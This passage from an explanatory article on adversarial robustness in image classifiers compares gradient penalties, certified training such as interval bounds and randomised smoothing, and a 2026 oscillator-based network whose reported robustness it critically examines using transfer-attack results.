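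The linear estimate becomes less accurate as perturbations get larger, and the gap to adversarial training also grew, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Under 100 steps of PGD, the gap kept growing at larger budgets but stayed below 10 points through 32/255.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin-B with a penalty that encourages the gradients of its class scores to align with the edges in each picture, regardless of the gradients' size. They chose this penalty because robust networks tend to have gradients concentrated on the edges of objects. The model's accuracy was 35.02% under AutoAttack and 76.80% on clean images.

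### Proofs in place of attacks

Certified training aims for robustness that no later attack can refute. In interval bound training, the trainer replaces each pixel value with the interval from ε below it to ε above it and carries these intervals through the network layer by layer. This gives a lower bound on the logit for the correct class and an upper bound on the logit for every other class. Training minimises the loss on this worst combination. If the lower bound for the correct class is above all the upper bounds for the others, no permitted perturbation can change the prediction.

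The intervals are usually too wide because the calculation treats related values as independent. Suppose two features both equal x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. The excess width builds up over many layers, so training has to favour networks in which it stays small, which greatly reduces accuracy.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used the method in 2018 to prove robustness for about a third of the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, with clean accuracy of about 50%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so even with perfectly tight proofs, this network would have been less robust than the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues, which scored 53.42% under AutoAttack. On MNIST, by contrast, proven accuracy can come within a percentage point of the accuracy measured by attacks.

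Randomised smoothing starts with a network trained on images with Gaussian noise. To classify a picture, it adds fresh noise to many copies and returns the most common prediction. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability p above one half, the prediction cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is 0.64. The classifier has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. Noise in training gives no such guarantee to a network that classifies each picture only once.

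In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations with a Euclidean (ℓ₂) norm of up to 0.5. This norm measures the size of the whole change, so it is hard to compare with a per-pixel budget. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 gives a perturbation with a norm of 6.1, about twelve times as large. The certificate therefore covers a per-pixel budget of only about 0.33/255. The classifier may well be robust to larger changes, but the proof does not cover them.

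Pang and colleagues called certified methods promising but wrote that they did not yet match the best robustness measured by attacks. Unlike adversarial training, these methods bound the effect of every permitted perturbation instead of searching for a harmful one. The gradient penalty is closer to adversarial training but replaces the search with a linear estimate. Label smoothing, k-Winners-Take-All and the ensembles are add-ons used without adversarial training. Nothing in their training directly limits how far a small perturbation can move the output, which may be why they kept so little accuracy under strong attacks. The edge penalty has no such limit either, yet it kept 35%, so lacking a limit does not always predict a poor result.

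### Oscillatory predictive learning

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) reported another, much larger exception in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, where five networks trained only on unaltered or ordinarily augmented images averaged 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The leaderboard's record is 73.71%, set by a network whose training took about 358 times as much computation.

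Their network replaces ordinary neurons with oscillators. Each oscillator is an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction on a circle. At every step, it turns according to its own learned rotation, the input from the picture and the pull of neighbouring oscillators:

x ← normalise( x + γ · [ Ωx + Proj( y + Σ J x′ ) ] ).

Here x is the arrow, Ω its rotation, y the input, x′ the other arrows and J the learned strengths of their pull. Proj keeps only the part of the pull that turns the arrow, and γ sets the step size. The network has three blocks, each running three such steps. If a perturbation disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours may pull them back into line. Before learning the classes, the network trains for 400 epochs to predict its own features for one altered version of a picture from another.

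| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | PGD images made on a ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% | not given |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pre-training | 82.04% | 0.17% | not given |
| Oscillators | 84.99% | 64.98% | 67.05% |
| Oscillators with predictive pre-training | 86.81% | 76.63% | 70.59% |

The white-box attack was the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. It runs two forms of Auto-PGD and averages the gradient over 20 draws, because the oscillators start in random directions. The averaging accounts for this randomness, but the attack was not designed for the oscillators.

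The last column shows that the white-box attack missed many adversarial examples. Images made on an unrelated ResNet-50 lowered the full model's accuracy to 70.59%, 6 points below its accuracy under the white-box attack, which had complete access to the model. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further. They also point out that Square Attack was weaker than the white-box attack, as it should be, and that accuracy fell as PGD took more steps, but those checks can rule out only some of the ways an attack can fail.

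Transferred images usually do little harm to adversarially trained networks. Fu and colleagues found that they lowered one such network's accuracy by less than 2 points, whereas the oscillatory network lost 16. The two tests used different source networks, but the contrast is large. Predictive pre-training added 11.7 points under the white-box attack but only 3.5 on transferred images, so much of its apparent benefit may come from making the white-box attack less effective.

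Randomness is probably not the explanation, because a version with fixed starting directions scored 76.81%. The full AutoAttack could be run on that version, but the paper doesn't report such a test. An adaptive attack could start PGD from the transferred images, or average gradients over many nearby points, as the attack on k-Winners-Take-All did.

The robustness is also fragile. When the arrows could move in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Two runs in the appendix have identical listed settings but robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, although the five runs behind the main result had a standard deviation of only 0.76 points. Either the table omits a setting or training sometimes fails to produce the effect. The paper's tightest upper bound on the main model's robust accuracy is the transfer result of 70.59%, which is already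 3 points below the adversarially trained record.
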